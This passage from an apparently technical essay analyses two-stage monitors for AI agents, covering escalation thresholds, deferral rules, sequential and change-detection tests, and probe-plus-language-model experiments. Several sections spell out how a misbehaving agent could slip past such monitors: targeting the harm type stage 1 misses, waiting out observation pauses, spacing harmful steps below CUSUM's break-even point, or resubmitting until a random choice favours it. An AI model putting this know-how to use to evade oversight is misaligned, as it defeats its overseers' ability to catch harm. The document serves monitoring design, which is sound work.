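| 10% | 96% | 10 times | 2.3 times |
| 5.5% | 92% | 18 times | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 75% | 100 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.55% | 68% | 182 times | 3.0 times |

Cutting the escalation rate from 5.5 to 0.55 percent quadruples the share of harmful cases that never reach stage 2, from 8 to 32 percent. With the probe as stage 1, the cut also lowers the cascade's cost from 5.5 to 0.55 percent of the cost of full monitoring. This raises the cost reduction from 18-fold to 182-fold, but saves only about another 5 percent of the cost of full monitoring, because the cascade already saved 94.5 percent at the higher escalation rate. With the small language model as stage 1, the same cut barely changes the cost and loses just as much detection.

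The stage 1 scores of real harmful actions are unlikely to form a single bell curve. Suppose a tenth of harmful actions are of a kind that stage 1 scores exactly like harmless ones. At an escalation rate of 5.5 percent, stage 1 then passes on 83 percent of all harmful actions. Escalating 20 percent of cases raises that to 91 percent, and escalating half raises it only to 95 percent. Lowering the threshold works well for harmful actions that score slightly above harmless ones, but it catches those that score the same only by escalating an equal share of harmless actions.

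### Which cases to escalate

So far stage 1 has escalated the cases that score highest. The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, shows that this is the right choice when the scores rank cases by likelihood ratio. Of all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest detection rate. If a test flagged a group of cases with a ratio of 5 and cleared a group with a ratio of 50 that contained equally many harmless cases, swapping the two groups would raise the detection rate and leave the false alarm rate unchanged.

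In the bell-curve example, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a simple threshold on the score is optimal. The ratio at the threshold also determines how much a detection must be worth to justify escalation. At an escalation rate of 5.5 percent, the least suspicious case that stage 1 escalates has a ratio of about 1.3, which at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 gives it about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being harmful. If a stage 2 run costs one cent and catches 80 percent of harm, escalating that case is worth the money only if a detection is worth more than about $94. At an escalation rate of 0.55 percent, this break-even value is about $5. A developer who sets the threshold there is valuing a detection at about that amount, which seems far too low for a deleted repository or a leaked access token.

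Used this way, the lemma maximises stage 1's own detection rate. But passing on a harmful case achieves nothing if stage 2 clears it. To maximise the whole cascade's detection rate, stage 1 should rank cases by the probability that they are harmful and that stage 2 would flag them.

The lemma also doesn't cover cases that are too suspicious to need a second look. In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should hand a case over instead of deciding it, if every handover carries the same fixed loss. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a handover a loss of 0.1, the classifier should hand over every case whose probability of being harmful is between 10 and 90 percent, because deciding has a lower expected loss outside that range. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) gives the general form, a band of probabilities centred on one half.

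The uncertainty band should be asymmetrical, because a missed harm usually costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose a stage 2 run costs 1, a false alarm 10 and a miss 5,000. Checking a case then has a lower expected cost than clearing it or flagging it outright when the probability of harm is between 1 in 5,000 and 90 percent. The lower edge of this band is close to the base rate. A symmetrical band from 10 to 90 percent would be useless for monitoring, because hardly any action has a 10 percent chance of being harmful.

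The weak point of Chow's rule is its assumption that the classifier's probabilities are exact. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Telling a chance of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000 is hard with only a handful of real incidents to learn from.

Chow's rule also treats whoever receives the case as infallible. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, dropped that assumption. Their optimal rule runs the second classifier when

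P(stage 2 is right) − P(stage 1 is right) > c,

where both probabilities are for the case at hand and c is the cost of running stage 2, measured in errors. A difficult case isn't worth escalating if stage 2 would find it just as difficult. The best cases to escalate are those where stage 2 is likely to change a wrong decision into a right one.

Under the veto rule, stage 1 clears every case it doesn't escalate. The expected benefit of escalating a case is therefore

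P(harmful and stage 2 flags it) × cost of a miss − P(harmless and stage 2 flags it) × cost of a false alarm.

With a fixed budget, the developer should divide this benefit by what stage 2 would cost on that case and escalate the cases with the highest ratios first. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for reviews that all use the same amount of budget. The best policy picks the cases with the largest expected savings and stops when no savings remain, and each extra review saves no more than the one before. For longer cascades, Bouchard derives the matching condition that, at the optimum, the last case escalated at every threshold brings the same expected gain per unit of cost. Otherwise the developer could do better by moving budget from one threshold to another.

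### When stage 1's confidence is enough

None of these rules can be applied exactly, because nobody knows what stage 2 would decide without running it. Most cascades escalate the cases where stage 1 is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is as good as the optimal rule if ranking cases by stage 1's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two stages. That holds, for example, when stage 2 is equally reliable on every case.

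They also used image classifiers to test three situations where escalating by stage 1's confidence fails. In the first, stage 1 was a small general-purpose network, and stage 2 was a larger network trained on every dog picture in the collection and a varying share of the other pictures. When stage 2 had trained on all the others, escalating by confidence worked about as well as any other rule. When it had trained on only 2 or 4 percent of them, escalations were wasted on pictures of other things, which stage 2 classified badly. In the second, some training images had random labels, so neither network could do well on those classes, but images from them were still escalated. In the third, some classes were rare in training and common in testing. The larger network handled these classes better, but stage 1's confidence didn't indicate where it would do so.

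Agent monitors can run into all three problems. Stage 2 may be good at recognising network intrusions and bad at recognising data leaks. Whether a command is harmful may depend on something that isn't in the record, such as whether a colleague still needs the files. Agents also keep getting new tools.

Jitkrittum and colleagues' remedy is a small extra model that uses stage 1's output to predict where stage 1 will be wrong and stage 2 right. It beat plain confidence in all three situations, though in one test it overfitted, doing well on its training data but badly on new images. Training it requires running stage 2 on a sample of labelled cases, and harmful cases are scarce.

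Bouchard gives a formula for how much a confidence score is worth. It uses the *AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. Let A₁ be the AUROC of stage 1's score for stage 1's own correctness, and A₂ the AUROC of *the same score* for stage 2's correctness. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of cases at random is

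a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

If two models are 70 and 85 percent accurate and A₁ is 0.8, the gain is 5.0 percentage points when A₂ is 0.6. If A₂ is also 0.8, because the score mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, the gain is only 2.5 points.

Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores. He held A₁ at 0.9 and made the scores depend more and more on difficulty that all the models shared. The gain over random escalation fell on all five benchmarks and ended below zero on three. A score that predicts stage 1's errors very well can therefore be worse than random choice for deciding what to escalate. These experiments measured accuracy on exam-style questions, where wrong answers are common, so the size of the effects won't carry over to rare harm, but the reasoning should.

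### Setting two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues describe a way to find the best pair of thresholds for the uncertainty band rule on a set of labelled cases. The developer starts by sending every case to the language model, then sorts the cases by probe score and moves them to the probe one at a time from either end. The probe clears the lowest-scoring cases and flags the highest-scoring ones. Each move saves one run of the language model and changes the total error a little, sometimes reducing it. Since the two ends don't affect each other, the developer can always take the next case from whichever end adds less error per run saved. This gives the lowest error achievable for each number of language model runs.

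With real data the error changes in jumps, and a single handover can look bad even though the next few would more than make up for it. The method therefore smooths each end's curve into a bowl shape. A developer can reach the points between two actual policies by choosing randomly between them for each case. The policy with the lowest error is always a single pair of thresholds, so it never needs this randomness. Meeting an exact budget might require it, but Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker can resubmit a request until the random choice favours them.

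The thresholds are optimal only for the cases and error weights used to choose them. If a large share of the test prompts are attacks, the thresholds will be wrong for traffic with one attack in 10,000, unless the developer reweights the test set.

### When someone chooses the case

All these rates are averages over a set of harmful cases, but an adversary can choose which kind of case to attempt. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harmful action. Stage 1 passes on 99 percent of what stage 2 would catch for nine of them, and 40 percent for the tenth. Average retention is 93 percent, but it drops to 40 percent against an adversary who has discovered this and uses only the tenth kind.

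Adding a stage 1 that is cheap to run gives an attacker a second target that is probably easier than the first, and getting past it is enough to avoid detection. High average retention therefore doesn't guarantee high retention in the worst case.

One reply is to escalate some cleared cases at random. If stage 2 also checks a random share q of the cases that stage 1 clears, an action that always fools stage 1 still has a chance of q × d₂ of being caught. The relative cost rises to r + e + q(1 − e). For the probe cascade with an 18-fold saving, and a stage 2 that catches 80 percent of harm, this works out as follows:

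| Random checks | Saving | Chance of catching an action that fools stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 times | 0% |
| 1% | 16 times | 0.8% |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 8% |

That does little against a single destructive command. Against an agent that has to misbehave repeatedly it is more useful. With 1 percent random checks, the chance of at least one detection passes 50 percent after 87 actions, provided that stage 2's errors on them are independent. Unlike the random policies that Kramár and colleagues warn about, these checks come on top of a fixed threshold, so no case gets less scrutiny than before. But they deter an attacker only if getting caught has consequences. (Random checks also help a developer measure what stage 1 misses.)

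Averaging the two scores is another partial defence. If an attacker fools stage 2 but not stage 1, a high stage 1 score can still pull the average over the threshold, whereas the veto rule would clear the action. But averaging can't help with actions that stage 1 clears, because they have no stage 2 score unless stage 2 runs on every action.

### Predictions

The mathematics makes several predictions that developers can check against experiments and logs:

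- The saving levels off at 1/r. If a developer reports a larger one, the figure probably leaves out part of stage 1's cost.
- As the escalation rate falls, detection drops slowly at first and then quickly. If raising the rate from 5 to 20 percent recovers hardly any misses, stage 1 probably can't recognise some kinds of harm at all.
- Where two monitors tend to miss the same harms, retention is higher than stage 1's detection rate, and the difference shrinks as stage 2 improves.
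- In such a pair, stage 2 does worse on the harmful cases that stage 1 clears than on those it escalates.
- A cascade makes fewer errors than stage 2 alone only if stage 1 is right on some cases that stage 2 gets wrong. Pairs of similar language models should therefore gain less than a probe and a language model.
- Retention is lower on attacks that people have designed to fool stage 1 than on ordinary examples of harm, even when stage 2 catches both equally well.

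## Sequential testing: how much evidence before deciding

The rules in the previous sections treat each action separately. But an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and weak evidence from several steps can add up. *Sequential testing* is the branch of statistics that deals with evidence arriving one piece at a time. It helps a developer work out how long to wait before deciding, how many errors to expect and, in some versions, when to gather better evidence.

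### Wald's test

The basic method is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). For an agent, the two hypotheses are that the whole trajectory is good and that the whole trajectory is bad. The test starts with the number 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of the monitor's report. If the product reaches an upper boundary, the test stops and flags the agent. If it falls to a lower boundary, the test stops and clears the agent. Otherwise, the test continues to the next step.

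The developer chooses the boundaries by deciding which error rates are tolerable. If a is the share of good trajectories that the test may flag, and b is the share of bad ones that it may clear, then

upper boundary = (1 − b)/a

lower boundary = b/(1 − a).

This is because every run that ends exactly at the upper boundary, U, is U times as probable in a bad trajectory as in a good one. Together, these runs have probability 1 − b in bad trajectories and a in good ones, so U must be (1 − b)/a. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary.

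The last step usually carries the product a little past the boundary, so the formulas are approximations. The true error rates can be only slightly higher than intended. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves that the false alarm rate can't exceed 1 divided by the upper boundary, and that the miss rate can't exceed the lower boundary.

Suppose a cheap monitor flags 5 percent of the steps in good trajectories and 30 percent of the steps in bad ones.

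| Monitor's report | Good trajectory | Bad trajectory | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 5% | 30% | 6 | +1.79 |
| No flag | 95% | 70% | 0.737 | −0.31 |

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.05, the boundaries are 950 and 0.05. Four flags in a row are enough to flag the agent, since 6⁴ is 1,296, which is above 950. Ten unflagged steps in a row are enough to clear it. About six unflagged steps cancel one flag.

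The average length of the test is easiest to find with logarithms, because they turn the multiplication into addition. In a bad trajectory the logarithm rises by an average of 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31, or 0.324 per step. It ends at about 6.86 in 95 percent of runs and at about −2.99 in the rest, which averages 6.36. *Wald's identity* states that the average final total equals the average number of steps times the average change per step. The test therefore needs about 6.36 / 0.324, or 20 steps, to decide about a bad agent. In a good trajectory the logarithm falls by 0.2 per step, and the same calculation gives about 15 steps. (The true averages are slightly higher because of the overshoot.)

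A test that uses a fixed number of steps would need 41 to reach these error rates, and would flag the agent if the monitor flagged at least eight of them. Deciding early therefore saves more than half of the steps on average, even with a monitor that misses 70 percent of individual bad steps.

If 1 trajectory in 10,000 is bad, a likelihood ratio of 950 still means that a flagged trajectory has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being bad. A flag from this test is therefore a better reason to run stage 2 than to shut the agent down.

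### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with false alarm and miss rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. This holds both when the trajectory is good and when it is bad.

The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average for both good and bad agents, so even a test allowed to take longer over bad agents could not clear good ones sooner on average.

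The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, which is one of two known candidates. It also concerns only averages, so an individual run can last much longer than 41 steps. A developer who needs a decision by a fixed deadline has to cut the test off and accept more errors.

### Harm in a single step

Wald's test is ineffective against an agent that does all its damage in one command. Suppose the agent's only bad step is step 12, when it deletes the shared branches. Because the earlier steps were harmless, the product of likelihood ratios is probably well below 1 by then, and the test may already have cleared the agent and stopped. If the test is still running and the monitor flags the step, the product goes up sixfold, but it must reach 950 to raise an alarm.

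Lowering the upper boundary to 6 would let a single flag at the start raise the alarm. But the monitor flags one good step in twenty, so the developer would again have the false alarms of the cheap monitor alone. For one step to justify an alarm at the original standard, it must have a likelihood ratio of at least 950. A monitor that catches 95 percent of bad steps would therefore have to flag at most 0.1 percent of good ones.

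Accumulating evidence helps only when more evidence will arrive, as when an agent copies files out of a network over an afternoon or keeps probing for passwords. To catch a single irreversible action, the developer still needs a stage 1 that scores each action well and a stage 2 that runs before the action takes effect.

### WaldBoost: Wald's test inside a cascade

Wald's test can also determine how long to examine a *single* case. *WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) applied it to face detection. Each feature of an image window is an observation, and the test determines after each one whether to stop. WaldBoost needs only the two error rates for the whole detector, whereas the designer of the Viola–Jones detector had to set targets for every stage.

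Wald's theorem didn't apply directly. It assumes the order of the observations is given, but a designer of face detectors can choose among many features. The features also overlap heavily, so multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would count the same evidence several times. Šochman and Matas used AdaBoost to choose the features and their order. They then replaced the likelihood ratio with AdaBoost's running total of votes, because with enough features that total ranks windows in the same order as the true ratio.

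In a later talk on WaldBoost, Šochman and Matas describe a one-sided version for rare targets, which can reject a window early but accepts one only after computing every feature. Faces are so rare that this hardly affects the average speed. If the designer tolerates missing 5 percent of faces, the upper boundary for rejection is 1/0.05, or 20. After each feature, the training program picks the highest threshold at which the share of non-faces below it is at least 20 times the share of faces below it. For example, it can reject 40 percent of the non-faces if it loses no more than 2 percent of the faces. Since the rejected non-faces can't add up to more than 100 percent, the lost faces can't add up to more than 5 percent, at least in theory.

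The 2005 paper reports detection rates comparable to those of the best detectors of the day, with a shorter average evaluation time. The slides show WaldBoost and a conventional cascade on the same ROC plot, labeled 3.32 and 25.16 without a unit. These numbers are probably average measurements per window, which would make WaldBoost more than seven times as fast.

The 20-to-1 rule also applies to agent monitors. In the earlier bell-curve example, an escalation rate of 5.5 percent clears 94.5 percent of harmless cases and about 8 percent of harmful ones, a ratio of about 12. A developer who tolerates 5 percent misses at stage 1 should therefore escalate more. An escalation rate of 10 percent raises the ratio to about 21, just above the required 20.

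Šochman and Matas also trained WaldBoost to imitate slow programs, using the programs' outputs on a pool of images as labels. One program that picks out salient points in an image took 108 seconds, and its imitation took 0.76 seconds. Training stage 1 on stage 2's verdicts uses the same idea. This approach provides plenty of labels, but the imitation also learns the slow program's mistakes.

### When an agent turns bad later

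Wald's test stops permanently once it clears an agent. This is dangerous because an agent that behaved well for 200 steps may then read a web page containing hostile instructions. Removing the lower boundary so that the test keeps running doesn't solve the problem. After 1,000 good steps, the log-likelihood ratio would be about −200, and the agent would have to misbehave for about 600 steps just to bring it back to zero.

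*Change detection* deals with this case. It assumes that observations follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and another one afterwards, and it tries to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change. The standard method is *CUSUM* (for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It adds up the logarithms as before but never lets the sum go below zero:

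new score = max(0, old score + log likelihood ratio of this step).

An agent therefore cannot build up credit from good behaviour to offset later flags. In the running example, each flag adds 1.79 to the score and each unflagged step subtracts 0.31. The score stays near zero while the agent is good and climbs by 0.324 per step on average once the agent turns bad. CUSUM raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

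A low threshold raises alarms quickly, but many are false. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose average shifts after 500 observations by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

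If T is the average number of steps between false alarms that the developer requires, a threshold of ln T is always high enough. The delay is then, to a first approximation,

delay ≈ ln T / average rise per step after the change.

The denominator is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how easily observations from one distribution can be told apart from those of another. For T = 10,000, the delay is 9.21 / 0.324, or about 28 steps.

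| Steps between false alarms | Threshold | Approximate delay | False alarms per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 21 steps | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 28 steps | 100 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 36 steps | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 43 steps | 1 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about seven steps of delay. For the company whose agents take a million actions a day, the second row corresponds to at most about 100 false alarms a day, compared with about 50,000 if every flag from this monitor raised an alarm.

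Gary Lorden measured CUSUM's delay in the worst case, over every possible time of the change and every possible history before it. He proved that as false alarms become rarer, the fraction by which any other method could shorten that delay approaches zero. Xie and colleagues report that later work showed a slightly modified CUSUM to be exactly optimal at any false alarm rate. These results again assume independent observations and known distributions, and also that the change lasts.

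When a single step does the harm, the right goal is to detect a change at the very moment it happens. The *Shewhart chart*, an older tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm whenever the current observation alone looks suspicious enough. Xie and colleagues explain that it maximises the chance of immediate detection for a given false alarm rate. The ordinary monitors in the previous sections, which apply a threshold to each action's score, are effectively Shewhart charts. CUSUM stores only one number per agent, so a developer can run it alongside a Shewhart chart on the same scores, though their false alarms add up.

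### Skipping observations while suspicion is low

Classical change detection uses every observation. Staged monitoring exists because good observations take a lot of resources, and later research takes those resources into account. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) wanted to conserve the batteries of sensors that watch bridges or wildlife for months. They suggest that such sensors could also trigger more sophisticated and costly ones.

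The method tracks the probability that the change has already happened. It raises the alarm when that probability reaches an upper threshold, and skips observations while the probability is below a lower one. The probability still rises while observations are skipped, since the change could happen at any step, and the detector resumes observing when it reaches the lower threshold.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning bad at each step, and the lower threshold is 1 in 1,000. The monitor can then skip about the first ten steps. If it checks the next step and doesn't flag it, the probability that the agent has turned bad falls by roughly a quarter, and the monitor can skip a couple more steps.

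Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that as the tolerated chance of a false alarm goes to zero, the detection delay of their method, which skips some observations, approaches that of the best method that uses every observation. The proof requires independent observations, known distributions and a known, constant chance of change at each step. In simulations with a false alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, the method could skip a quarter of the observations before the change with almost no extra delay, and up to 70 percent with 10 percent more delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey, gives a more conservative figure of over half for the same increase in delay.

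Nobody knows the chance that an agent turns bad at a given step. The follow-up paper, *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012), is more relevant to monitoring because its version of CUSUM doesn't need that probability. It lets the score go below zero. While the score is negative, the detector skips observations and adds a small fixed amount μ to the score at each step. It starts observing again when the score returns to zero, so the pause is longer when the last observations were more reassuring.

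They proved three things about this method:

- It raises false alarms no more often than ordinary CUSUM with the same threshold.
- The developer can meet any limit on the share of steps observed before the change by choosing μ, whatever the alarm threshold.
- The average delay exceeds CUSUM's by at most a constant, which doesn't grow as the developer raises the threshold.

The proofs assume independent observations and two known distributions that differ by a finite amount. Keeping Lorden's worst-case delay finite also requires a lower limit on the score. Otherwise, a single observation that strongly indicates normal behavior could lower the score so far that detection is delayed for an arbitrarily long time.

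In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, observing half of the steps added little delay, and observing a quarter added about six steps. Skipping at random did considerably worse, because a random rule keeps skipping after the change, when every observation is valuable. The adapted CUSUM skips mainly when the score is low and observes nearly every step once the score has risen.

For the running example, the approximate formula gives μ = 0.022 if the developer wants to observe 10 percent of good steps. With this value, the monitor would pause for 14 steps after a single unflagged step.

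This is the closest theory to staged monitoring, with stage 2 as the observation that can be skipped. It underestimates a cascade's performance in one way, since a skipped step provides no information, whereas a cascade still has stage 1's score for it. It greatly overestimates performance in another way, because skipping steps loses little only when a change lasts until the detector looks again. If the harm takes a single step, a monitor that observes 10 percent of steps while suspicion is low will miss about 90 percent of such harm, even if it makes no errors on the steps it observes. An agent that knows the rule for skipping can also wait for a pause in observation. Random skipping is less efficient but harder to exploit.

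### Choosing between a weak and a strong monitor

A developer may have to choose which monitor to run next, rather than whether to look. The statistician Herman Chernoff solved a general version of this problem in 1959. In his version, a scientist wants to know which of several hypotheses is true, can choose a new experiment after every result, and pays the same amount for each experiment.

Chernoff's rule is to run the experiment that would best separate the hypothesis that currently looks most likely from its closest rival, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The scientist stops once the evidence is strong enough relative to the cost of another experiment. Chernoff proved that as this cost goes to zero, the ratio of the total expected cost of experiments and errors to the lowest achievable approaches 1. Another procedure can do substantially better under one hypothesis only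 by doing far worse under another. The theorem assumes a finite number of hypotheses and experiments, known distributions, and an independent result each time an experiment is run.

When experiments differ in cost, a natural comparison is the information each provides per unit of cost. Suppose stage 2 flags 0.1 percent of good steps and 50 percent of bad ones, and costs five times as much as the cheap monitor.

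| | Cheap monitor | Stage 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per step if the agent is good | 0.20 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| Information per step if the agent is bad | 0.32 | 2.76 | 8.5 |

Stage 2 costs five times as much as stage 1. While the agent looks good, stage 2 provides only 3.4 times as much information, so stage 1 provides more information for its cost. Once the agent looks bad, stage 2 provides 8.5 times as much information and becomes the better choice. Chernoff's rule therefore produces a staged monitor without anyone deciding in advance to have two stages.

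But if stage 2 costs 1,000 times as much as stage 1, as it would if stage 1 were an activation probe, the rule never runs stage 2. The theory assumes that more observations can always make up for a lack of information, and a thousand readings from a weak monitor would indeed outweigh one from a strong monitor. An agent may finish its task in 50 steps, though, and running the same probe on the same step again yields the same score. When the costs differ this much, the case for stage 2 rests on the harm the agent can do while evidence accumulates, which Chernoff's calculation leaves out.

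### Checking at every step

A developer who checks the evidence after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a test has a 1 percent false alarm rate and the developer applies it separately to each of 100 independent steps, it will flag 63 percent of good trajectories at least once. Statisticians now often handle this problem with *e-processes*, which remain valid however often someone checks them.

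Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, explain the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money, bets at each step against the hypothesis that all is well, and can never go into debt. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to profit. A large gain is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

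*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, makes this exact. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1,000. The expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 1,000 can't exceed 1 in 1,000.

The product in Wald's test is an e-process. In a good trajectory, a step multiplies it by 6 with probability 5 percent and by 0.737 with probability 95 percent, so the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1. A developer who sounds the alarm when the product reaches 1,000 instead of 950 can therefore watch the agent for as long as it runs, stop at any time, and still flag at most one good trajectory in 1,000.

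The betting interpretation of the product also needs much weaker assumptions than Wald's theorem. The guarantee on false alarms holds as long as the chance of a flag at each step of a good trajectory, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 5 percent. The steps needn't be independent, and the 30 percent figure for bad trajectories can be wrong, although an error makes the bets less profitable and so delays detection. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which applies such tests to agents, shows that when both distributions are known, no e-process has a higher expected logarithm of wealth on bad trajectories than the likelihood ratio.

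Like the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, a single e-process falls close to zero while the agent is good, so the gambler has little left to bet when the agent turns bad. One solution for a task of 200 steps is to put 1/200 of the initial money in a separate account for each step and start betting with that account only when the step arrives. The total is still an e-process, so the same alarm level works. But the account opened when the agent turns bad has to grow 200,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. That takes about 38 steps instead of 21, so not knowing when the agent will turn bad delays the alarm by about 17 steps.

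The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, a relative of CUSUM, opens a new account with a full unit at every step. It is faster, but its guarantee is weaker because, like CUSUM, it limits only the average frequency of false alarms. If the agent runs for long enough, a false alarm will occur.

All these guarantees concern the monitor's signal. Lee and colleagues used e-processes to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, and they note that their guarantee covers how the signal behaves, not whether the answer is right. Similarly, Ville's inequality can limit how often a good agent's flags trigger an alarm, but it can't help a monitor recognise data theft.

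### How agents break the assumptions

The tests require estimates of how often the monitor flags good and bad steps. Developers can estimate the rate for good steps from ordinary traffic, but that rate changes when agents get new tools or new kinds of task. If it rises from 5 to 10 percent and the developer doesn't notice, the false alarm rate of Wald's test in the running example rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 5 percent. The rate for bad steps is even less certain because there are so few examples. If the monitor flags only 15 percent of a bad agent's steps, the test takes about 38 steps on average and clears the agent in two cases out of three.

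Steps aren't independent either. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the scores in an agent's trajectory generally depend on one another in complex ways. A monitor that rereads the whole record may react to the same suspicious sentence at every step. In the running example, four flags in a row raise an alarm. If steps were independent, only about 6 good trajectories in a million would begin with four flags. If the overall flag rate is still 5 percent but each flag has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, 2.6 percent of good trajectories begin that way, about 4,000 times as many. An e-process based on a 5 percent chance of a flag at every step has the same problem, because the chance right after a flag is 80 percent. The developer has to model the dependence or count a run of related flags only once.

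The assumption of a lasting signal is the hardest to repair. CUSUM is designed to detect an agent that misbehaves at every step once it turns bad, but a misbehaving agent mostly does ordinary work. Suppose the monitor flags 30 percent of bad steps and 5 percent of good ones, and CUSUM is set up for those rates. Its score then rises on average only if more than about 14.6 percent of all steps are flagged, which requires the agent to misbehave on at least 38 percent of its steps. Below that break-even point, ordinary steps lower the score toward zero faster than bad steps raise it, and CUSUM raises an alarm only when several flags fall close together. A developer can lower the break-even point by testing for a flag rate of 10 percent instead of 30, but evidence then accumulates more slowly, and an agent can still stay below the new break-even point by spacing its harmful steps widely enough.

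## Experiments on fixed datasets: cheap probes backed by language models

Since 2025, several teams have built two-stage monitors and tested them on labelled prompts. The first stage is usually an activation probe and the second a language model. Their results give measured values for some of the numbers assumed in the previous sections, although most of these monitors classify what users write rather than what agents do.

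### How a probe works

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, which every layer of its network revises. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and uses lists of 8,192 numbers. A *linear probe* takes the lists from one layer and scores each token by multiplying every number in its list by a weight and adding up the results. It then combines the token scores into one score for the whole text, most simply by averaging them. An *attention probe* has a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts towards the average, and some other probes use the highest-scoring tokens.

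To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until harmful texts score high and harmless ones score low.

The probe itself adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

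Extracting the model's activations takes a little extra computation. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067 percent delay with eight. A developer may also want separate probes for many kinds of harm. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that the combined size of ordinary probes' weights then starts to matter, and tests a more compact design with 1,000 monitors running at once.

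### Adding a language model

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. A request for medical advice can qualify even if the user means well. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. The test used six datasets from other sources, including clinical notes, conversations about harming others and records of tool use. GPT-4o labelled these too. The team discarded ambiguous cases, which made the test easier than real traffic. They also kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, a very different mix from real traffic.

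The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, but at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations and the best language model monitor detected 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Stage 1 of a cascade can tolerate more false alarms, and they suggest a rate of 20 to 40 percent, at which their probes detect far more. When harm is rare, though, the escalation rate is also 20 to 40 percent. That would limit the saving to between 2.5-fold and fivefold, compared with 18-fold in the earlier example, where the rate was 5.5 percent.

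To build the cascades, the team sent between 10 and 100 percent of cases to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. Most of these cascades had a higher AUROC than either the probe or the language model alone when using the same amount of compute. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as stage 2, escalating 40 percent of cases did as well as running that model on every case. In general, the cascades matched a good language model with a third to a half of its compute.

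Averaging helped even when stage 2 was a fine-tuned Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, which on its own did worse than the probe, so the two must have made different mistakes. With the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade nearly matched the monitor's own AUROC with much less computation.

Some of the probe's mistakes were easy to understand. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when the team removed the word "emergency". It could also make the opposite mistake, rating high-stakes prompts as low-stakes when they advocated "responsible money laundering".

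### Which cases the cascades escalated

McKenzie and colleagues escalated the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. They wanted the cases where the probe was least certain, but its scores weren't accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.5 did not mean an even chance that the case was high-stakes. Half the test set was high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups and was a reasonable substitute.

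In real traffic with one harmful case in 10,000, the median case is harmless. In the earlier bell-curve example, escalating the 10 percent of cases with the highest scores sends the language model 96 percent of the harmful ones, while escalating the 10 percent closest to the median sends it only about 0.1 percent. The other harmful cases would keep their high probe scores, so the cascade would detect about as much as the probe alone and waste nearly all of the language model's work.

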